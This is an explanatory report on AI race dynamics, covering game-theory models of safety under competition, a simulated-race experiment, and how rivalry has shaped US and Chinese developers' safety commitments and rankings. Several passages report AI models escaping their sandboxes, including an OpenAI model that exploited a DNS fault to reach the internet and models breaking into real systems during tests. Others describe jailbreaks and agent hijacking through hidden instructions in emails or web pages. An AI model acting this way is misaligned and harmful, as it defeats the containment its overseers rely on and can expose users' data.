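*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

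Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader wins with safety s, the follower's expected value is s(1 − e). To win instead, the follower must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected value of almost s − Δ. Undercutting the leader is therefore worthwhile if:

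s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level that the follower has no reason to undercut. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader can take full precautions.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Winner's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

Halving the enmity between rivals improves safety as much as doubling the leader's lead. A policy that widens the lead but makes the rivals more hostile could therefore leave safety no better.

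Unless enmity is at its maximum, both teams would prefer a safer race. With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's expected value is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2. If the leader could take full precautions and still win, these values would rise to 1 and 0.5. But the follower could then win with a safety level just under 0.8, which is worth more to it than 0.5. For the leader to take full precautions, the follower would have to promise not to do this, and the leader would have to believe the promise.

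The model measures a lead in the same units as precautions, so a lead in months has to be converted. If full precautions would delay a developer by a year, a six-month lead is a Δ of 0.5, which allows half of full precautions at e = 1 and all of them at e = 0.5. If full precautions took six months, the same lead would cover them even at e = 1. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody knows how long full precautions would take.

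The relevant lead is over the nearest rival. The best American model may be six or seven months ahead of the best Chinese one, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released their November 2026 flagships within eight days of one another. With a one-month lead and precautions that take a year, Δ is about 0.08. A large national lead does little for safety in this model if the leading company's closest competitor is in the same country and wants to win almost as badly.

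### More teams and better information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that differences in skill matter more than what a team gains by dropping precautions. The more teams there are, the closer the best two are likely to be. With n teams, the best team's average lead over the second is μ/(n + 1), so it is half as large with five teams as with two.

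The model has three versions, which differ in what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More information about the teams' capabilities makes this race more dangerous. A team that knows it is just behind can work out exactly how much it needs to cut safety to win, whereas a team that knows nothing about any team's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether a small cut would change the result.

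Both results have exceptions. If μ is high and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the weaker teams take the risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When enmity and μ are both low, a race in which teams know each other's capabilities can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams knew almost nothing about anyone's capability, even their own, because no one knew how hard it would be to build advanced AI. Developers can now compare their own systems with a rival's on the day it is released. According to the 2013 model, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous than it was then, although developers still do not know how hard the remaining steps are.

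The teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other. Real developers can adjust when they see a rival slow down or speed up, which can reverse the effect of information.

### When two firms can slow down together

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed rate g, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither firm is above the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits.

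A firm paces if it stays exactly on the threshold and races if it always develops at full speed. Its profits grow by α for each unit of capability it gains and shrink by β for each unit its rival gains. If both firms advance together at full speed, each firm's profits grow at a rate of α − β. If both pace, profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but the firms avoid the risk.

The comparison is simplest if the risk above the threshold is a constant λ per unit of time. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits. Starting from the threshold, with current profits set at 1, the two options are worth:

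- 1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both firms pace
- 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)) if both firms race

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). The right-hand side is the extra growth the firms would gain by racing. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, it is 0.05 per unit of time. If the unit is a year, both firms do better by pacing once the risk of disaster from racing exceeds about 5% a year.

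This calculation compares only two outcomes, so it does not show that pacing is an equilibrium. A firm might do better still by racing while its rival paces, depending on how the rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh show separately that if each firm can see the other's progress, pacing is an equilibrium once the risk reaches the same cutoff, because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to speed up too. But racing also remains an equilibrium until the risk reaches a second, higher cutoff. The example in the table uses g = 0.5, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1.

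| Risk of disaster (λ) | In the example | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.05 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.05 to 0.10 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.10 | Only pacing |

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A firm that slows down always loses some growth. It recovers part of that loss only if its rival slows down too, because the rival then takes fewer of its customers. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival races ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced. That small loss is enough to keep both firms racing, although both would prefer to slow down together.

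In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Pacing is in each firm's interest if its rival also paces, so each needs a reason to believe that the other will.

The range below the first cutoff is more worrying because the firms in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. In the example, racing is the only outcome at a risk of 4% a year, and the chance of a disaster within ten years is about one in three. People who would die in the disaster might judge that risk far too high, but the firms would have no reason of their own to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted harm to others.

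Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because it narrows the difference in growth between pacing and racing. Patience can also help, because the risk may rise as the race continues and patient firms give more weight to later risk. But firms may still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as capability.

In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead. The leader waits while the follower develops at full speed to catch up, and then the two advance together. If the leader is already far above the safety threshold, waiting takes too long and it prefers to keep racing. An agreement to pace is therefore easier to reach before the most capable models get far ahead of safety research, and a leader that insists on keeping its whole lead may not get this kind of agreement.

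### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

The argument so far assumes that each firm can see what its rival is doing, but real companies use new models internally before releasing them, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay, L, between when a firm develops a capability and when its rival can see it.

A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can race for a period L before anyone notices, which gives it a lead of L(1 − g). Its rival can then race too, but the lead remains because both now move at full speed. The longer cheating goes unnoticed, the more a firm can gain from it.

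The effect of the delay depends on the level of risk. Below the first cutoff, the firms never pace, however short the delay. Above the second cutoff, they can pace however long the delay, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm that escapes detection. Between the cutoffs, they can pace only if the delay is short enough. With the values in the table and a discount rate of 0.15, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about 2.1 units of time at a risk of 0.06, and 4.7 units at 0.07. At a risk of exactly 0.05, any delay makes cheating worthwhile.

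If the unit is a year, these limits on delay are long because profits in the example grow slowly by the standards of the AI industry. If every rate were ten times higher, the limits would be a tenth as long, at about two and a half months and a little under six months. Keeping a model internal for a few months could then prevent an agreement.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information usually makes a race more dangerous, but the effect depends on whether the participants can respond to each other. If they can't, a follower mainly uses the information to decide how much safety to give up. If they can, they can also use it to check that a rival is keeping its promise, and react if it stops. Publishing more about capabilities could therefore increase the pressure to race when there is no agreement, but help to sustain an agreement where one exists. Fudenberg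 and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

### How much of the danger comes from wanting to win

Companies might race because the first to arrive wins more customers, or because each bears only part of the damage its speed could cause. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

The model covers a future period from when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning to when it is better than human scientists in every field. Three companies each use half of their compute for capability research, 5% for safety, and the rest to serve customers. The model assumes that with this split, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

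Slowing down reduces the danger because it gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most capable systems arrive. But each of the three companies has two reasons to race. A company that slows down alone is less likely to win a commercial prize. It also takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the other two companies would bear two thirds of the losses from a catastrophe. A common rule would set the same research share for all three, at the level that is best for them jointly. Gan compares the race and the common rule with two other cases, each with only one of these reasons for racing.

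| Case | Share of compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 75% |
| Speed does not help a company win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each company counts all the danger its speed adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Under the common rule, the period lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the risk falls by 69 percentage points. The share of this drop in risk that comes from the contest for the prize depends on which change is calculated first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the drop. If companies first count all the danger they cause, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for 39% of the drop. The average of the two shares is 65%.

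The order matters because the two causes strengthen each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger it adds will accept much more danger for the same chance of winning. Neither cause alone would make the companies use close to half their compute for capability research.

The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan lowers the risk posed by a full-speed race to 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the difference if it is removed first, 20% if it is removed second, and 44% on average.

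These percentages do not show why companies race today, because Gan assumes that they spend half of their compute on capability research and then adjusts the strength of the contest until the model produces that figure. To explain such a race in the baseline, arriving a year earlier would have to multiply a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, which does not seem extreme. But no contest, however strong, produces the assumed race if the risk at full speed is below about 12% or the period is shorter than about 13 months. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk of catastrophe is 5% to 10%, which is below the 12% limit. Gan points out that the model's figure should be higher than such estimates, since it is the risk if the fast race takes place.

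The model also gives a rough idea of what different policies could achieve:

- If one company adopts the research share of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves.
- If every company has to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the companies raise their research share to 75%. The risk falls only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limits speed.
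- The risk is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

The second result applies to the White House Accord, which requires controls and audits but does not limit speed. Gan concludes that the Accord can make the race safer but will not slow it. This conclusion assumes that companies can freely move compute from customers to research. They lose nothing by doing so in the model, which leaves out revenue from customers. Real companies need that revenue, so they would probably offset less of the extra safety work by racing faster.

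Gan also finds that if companies all published their capability findings at once, they would slow down to the pace of the common rule because none could get ahead. Today's open-weight releases fall far short of this ideal because developers keep much of their research private, and whatever they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### How volunteers behaved in a simulated race

People do not always behave as game theory assumes, so Fernández Domingos and Han had volunteers play competing technology companies (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). They recruited 471 people online, and the main analysis covers 338 of them. The average age was 28.5, and 44% were from South Africa.

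The volunteers played in pairs. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's previous choice and position. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

Small payments in each round also favoured the Unsafe option. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The winner of the race received another 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

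A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

Excluding the first round, volunteers chose Unsafe in 64% of their decisions when the maximum risk was 10%, and in 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. The volunteers' willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices.

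The rules help explain why the higher risk had so little effect. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one chooses Unsafe just once and the other keeps choosing Safe, the first wins outright and can expect about 99 units, even with a maximum risk of 90%. Two players who always choose Unsafe do much worse than two who always choose Safe when the maximum risk is 60% or 90%. At 10% they do slightly better, so players facing that risk had little reason to cooperate on safety.

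The other player's previous choice was the best predictor of an Unsafe choice. In a simple version of the main analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the other player had just chosen Unsafe. A more detailed version gives a ratio of 1.9 for players who had just chosen Safe themselves. In the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance, the association was weaker and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

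The finding in the title is less secure. Volunteers who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but the statistical evidence that position mattered comes only from rounds after both players had chosen Safe. In those rounds, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and by about a quarter in another (p = 0.113). Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05, which only the first result meets, and narrowly. When the analysis treats all rounds alike, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the tests of position in advance, which makes a chance result more likely.

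The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risky behaviour than that falling behind makes them reckless. A Safe choice also made the other player more likely to choose Safe. But the volunteers were playing for a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a real developer's loss of control over its AI would harm everyone else too.

### Whether the models apply to states

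Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments do not maximise profit, however, which could make them more or less careful than companies. A government has more to lose from a disaster that kills its citizens, but it may also fear military defeat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if they could not bear to fall behind.

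*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the goal of a competing country with the formula:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

The factor ψ measures how strongly the countries compete. Under this formula, a country that pauses alone always loses security, so both keep racing and do as little safety work as they can. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side prefers to race whatever the other does. The formula includes defeat by a rival but not the damage from a disaster, so it leaves out the main reason for slowing down.

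*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather pause if it were sure the other would too, but it races if it has doubts. Reassurance can therefore be enough to secure an agreement, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma an agreement also needs penalties or rewards that change what each side wants.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and finds that pausing is in each state's own interest if that state considers a catastrophe bad enough.

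In a simplified example, winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −C, and the rival pauses. A state level with its rival has a 50% chance of winning if it also pauses, so pausing is worth 0.5. If racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and otherwise guarantees victory, it is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. The state should therefore race unless it thinks a catastrophe is at least 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. A state with a 90% chance of winning if it pauses has no reason to race, because pausing is worth 0.9 and racing is worth at most 0.85.

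Roussel and colleagues likewise find that racing is most tempting when states are nearly level. A large lead creates a different problem, because the leader may pause while the follower races to catch up. They also argue that rising public and expert concern about AI makes a pause more likely. But governments act on their own view of the danger, which may differ from the views found in surveys of the public and experts. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

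The value of winning is just as uncertain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If the loser could catch up a few months later, winning would be worth less and there would be less to lose by pausing. If the Chinese government does not expect a decisive result soon, as its refusal of H200 chips suggests, American officials who assume that it does may be racing harder than they need to.

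Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out the possibility that safety may also help a developer win. In *ai arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that teams need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. Customers and generals both want systems that follow instructions. If such benefits offset half of the progress lost to precautions, the leader can maintain twice as much safety, and s rises from 0.2 to 0.4 in the example with Δ = 0.2 and e = 1.

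Commercial incentives help less with the worst dangers. A company will fix a model that deletes its customers' files, even in a race. It gains much less commercially from checking whether a model would help a terrorist, or whether it behaves well only during tests. Companies under competitive pressure are most likely to cut this kind of work, which matters most for preventing misuse and loss of control.

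Rivals can also misjudge each other's progress. Suppose e = 1 and the true lead is 0.2, so the leader should choose a safety level of 0.2. If it thinks its lead is only 0.1, it cuts safety to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 80% to 90%. If it thinks its lead is 0.3, it chooses 0.3, and a better-informed follower wins by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1, so the chance of disaster is again about 90%. Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ by months, so such errors are likely. Claims that the gap has "effectively closed" could do harm if American leaders believed them and cut safety work.

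Several companies compete within both the United States and China, and they make most of the decisions about how much safety work to do. Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, and Roussel and colleagues only two states. The two governments could agree to slow down and still leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google racing one another. To change how the leading company behaves, their agreement would also have to bind its competitors at home.

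## What competition has done to safety practice

American developers have made some of their written safety promises depend on what their rivals do. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training and held back finished models while competitors were only weeks behind. Most of the competitive pressure on these companies comes from other American developers. China's influence is less direct. American officials cite China as a reason not to regulate, which leaves each company to decide alone how careful to be.

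### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI promises not to release such a model without sufficient safeguards. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development.

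OpenAI can lower these requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It reasons that the world would then be in more danger whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. It may lower them only if:

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
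- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this claim

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. The last condition, that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, offers little protection when the rival has almost none. The first condition, that weakening the safeguards must not add to the total risk, is stronger. If OpenAI's model is several months ahead of the rival's, it can probably do harm that the rival's cannot, so weakening its safeguards would violate this condition. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the condition.

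Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without any announcement. When a committee of OpenAI leaders reviews a model's safeguards, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to this review.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its original 2023 policy required it to pause training if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the measures the company will take whatever others do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. An appendix lists its commitments in three situations.

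| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
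| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

The two promises to delay may rarely apply. Three American companies released flagship models within eight days of one another in November 2026, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no competitor was close. The second promise depends on every relevant competitor, so one careless competitor in any country would release Anthropic from it. Anthropic has not promised any delay when rivals are both close and careless, the situation in which race models predict the least safety. It is still free to pause, as Anthropic (2026) clarified in April. The appendix on competitors remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy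 Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model partly because other companies' models pose similar risks, it must publish its reasoning and compare its safeguards with theirs. Its board and the trust that chooses most of the directors must also approve the decision. These requirements make the argument easier to check but do not remove its main weakness, which is that several developers could each argue correctly that their own model adds little to the danger, even if the combined danger is unacceptable.

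Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new policy:

- Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, which proved neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. Slower laboratory trials finished only after stronger models were available.
- Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
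- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND considers it impossible at present to protect a model's weights against the most capable intelligence services.

Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened and changed the policy in anticipation.

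Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change inside Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that earlier versions had allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, though he accepted that the company had given the impression of a binding promise. A critic replied on LessWrong that Anthropic had presented the old policy as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited the company with announcing the change openly but argued that it broke promises others had relied on. If rivals trust such promises less, they will find it harder to agree on a slowdown.

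Neither company's clause singles out China. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* lists OpenAI, Google and xAI as Anthropic's main competitors, followed by smaller Chinese developers with cheaper models. Because Chinese models are six to seven months behind, an American rival is more likely to release a model with a new dangerous capability first. A Chinese company could still weaken these commitments later by publishing a model with that capability and few safeguards.

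Foreign rivalry has had a more visible effect on military work. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons, citing global competition for AI leadership. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also moved away from their earlier bans on military use, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Defence contracts also bring in revenue, so it is hard to tell how much of this shift was caused by rivalry with China.

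### Pauses while rivals were close

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). That month it disclosed a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

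On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got limited internet access by exploiting a fault in the settings of DNS, the system that finds the computer behind a web address. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting the company's safety standards would take more time. On 18 November, a day after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which says that the company's new requirements slow down releases.

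OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. Under its 2025 framework, it should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but in August it had not yet decided whether Astra was Critical. It was also rewriting the framework as its models approached the thresholds. The timing gives outsiders reason for suspicion, although the changes OpenAI has since described are stricter. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use of models that can operate tools.

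Anthropic also found that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted six more weeks to improve its safeguards and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It had also limited its employees' use of one model. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes the aim as making sure safety measures keep up with development.

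A six-week delay uses up about a fifth of a six-to-seven-month lead over China, but it is more than five times the eight days between the American companies' flagship releases in November. Anthropic therefore risked losing more ground to OpenAI and Google than to any Chinese company.

These decisions show that companies can pause even in a close race, but they are weaker evidence that companies would pause over a danger that had not yet caused visible harm. OpenAI's pauses followed failures that had already embarrassed it and could lead to lawsuits or new laws. CyberScoop reports that models from Google, Meta and other companies had also escaped their test environments that summer. Their developers therefore had reason to slow down at the same time, so each had less to lose by doing so. A company can also delay a release while continuing much of its research, and outsiders cannot see how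 much work stopped.

Competition can raise standards as well as lower them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy responsible practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices influenced their choice, and says this makes those companies more interested in the practices. OpenAI published its first safety framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind published its own five months after that. Governments were also pressing companies for such policies, so Anthropic's example was probably only part of the reason.

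Amodei acknowledges that this influence is strongest when Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. Companies can also copy each other in weakening safety practices. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Although companies promised less in 2026, they paused more. Safety now depends more on managers' judgement, which can change faster than a public policy.

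### China as an argument against regulation

American officials are more open than companies about citing China as a reason not to slow down. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance asked what would happen if the United States paused and China did not. When the White House published its AI Action Plan that July, David Sacks said the country had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that described a race with adversaries and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In May 2026, he cited the American lead over China as a reason for cancelling the first version of his order on model testing.

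This argument is strongest against a long halt that applies only to American companies. It is much weaker against rules that require companies to publish safety plans or report accidents, because complying would use up little of a six- or seven-month lead. Amodei also cites authoritarian states as a reason not to stop AI development, but he supports legal limits on its speed and export controls to protect the American lead. People who agree about the danger from China can therefore hold different views on regulation.

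Legislators passed several laws despite the argument. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. California's governor signed a frontier AI law, SB 53, that September. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. As Anthropic notes, governments in California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

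These laws would not have prevented the clauses on rivals. SB 53 makes companies' safety promises more reliable but sets no minimum level of safety. A company can weaken its safety framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change, though it can be fined for making false claims about following the framework.

Officials who cite China also add indirectly to the pressure from domestic rivals, because their argument has helped to delay federal action. Only the federal government could easily bind all the leading American companies at once, and Anthropic gave its slowness to act as one reason for not committing itself alone.

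### Safety rules and commitments in China

China has more binding national rules for AI than the United States, but they deal mainly with what AI systems show and say to the public. Besides the registration and content tests that help the state control chatbots, companies have had to label AI-generated material since September 2025. Some labels must be visible or audible to users, and others are hidden in the file's data. China also regulates chatbots that imitate human personalities. The draft rules of December 2025 required providers to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over if a user talked about suicide.

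The Chinese government's guidance covers more extreme dangers. In September 2025, a standards committee under the internet regulator published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which addresses loss of control over AI and its misuse to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is not binding, but Chinese committees often turn such guidance into technical standards later.

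Chinese companies have made voluntary promises too. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments to test their models for safety, protect data and be more open. Unlike OpenAI's framework, these commitments set no level of capability at which a company must stop. Z.ai has also signed the international commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, under which developers agree to define unacceptable levels of risk.

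The most detailed Chinese framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework, published in July 2025, uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. The laboratory also tested Chinese and foreign models for dangerous abilities, including hacking, help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication. It reported that some models had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red line.

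China's leading companies publish much less about such tests. DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, but they mainly covered harmful answers and resistance to jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found major gaps in what Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed about their risk assessments, and similar gaps at xAI and Meta. Z.ai said it was preparing a plan for risks to humanity's survival. It later delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights, which shows that a Chinese company can also hold back a model for safety reasons.

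### How developers score

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is the broadest comparison of developers in the two countries. An independent panel uses public material and the companies' survey answers to grade them in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and planning for existential risks. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The ranks for late 2025 come from Fortune (2025). The 2026 ranks are based on the published grades and the order of the companies on the institute's scorecard.

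| Company | Country | Rank, December 2025 | Rank, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 1 | 1 | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2 | 2 | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 3 | 3 | C |
| Meta | United States | 6 | 4 | above F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 8 | 5 or 6 | above F |
| Z.ai | China | 5 | 5 or 6 | above F |
| xAI | United States | 4 | 7 | F |
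| DeepSeek | China | 7 | 8 | F |
| Mistral | France | not included | 9 | F |

The five American companies have an average rank of 3.4, and the three Chinese companies 6.3. Without the three frontier developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the American average is 5.5, so they account for most of the gap between the countries. These averages are rough because ranks do not show how far apart the scores are.

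Even the highest-scoring AI companies get poor grades for safety. Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave none of the eight companies higher than a D for its plans to deal with existential risks, and five failed.

The index is not a reliable measure of how safe each company's models are, because it gives credit for published policies, which a company may not follow. It may also underrate Chinese companies, because they send some of their test results to regulators instead of publishing them. The Future of Life Institute is based in the United States and campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, so its priorities may differ from those of Chinese experts. But it gave xAI a failing grade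 and criticised Anthropic's military work, so it has not simply favoured American companies.

Tests of the models themselves show a larger difference between the countries. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used publicly known jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models gave harmful help in 95% to 100% of tests and the American models in 5% to 12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

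CAISI also tests for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it does something harmful, such as sending the attacker its user's private data. CAISI's 2025 results suggested that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using leading American models.

More recent results vary by company. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 may resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI has tested, but it helped with cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with hacking tasks without resistance in a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AISI, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It was also the best at hacking of the open-weight models CAISI had tested,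 scoring 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, ahead of GLM-5.2.

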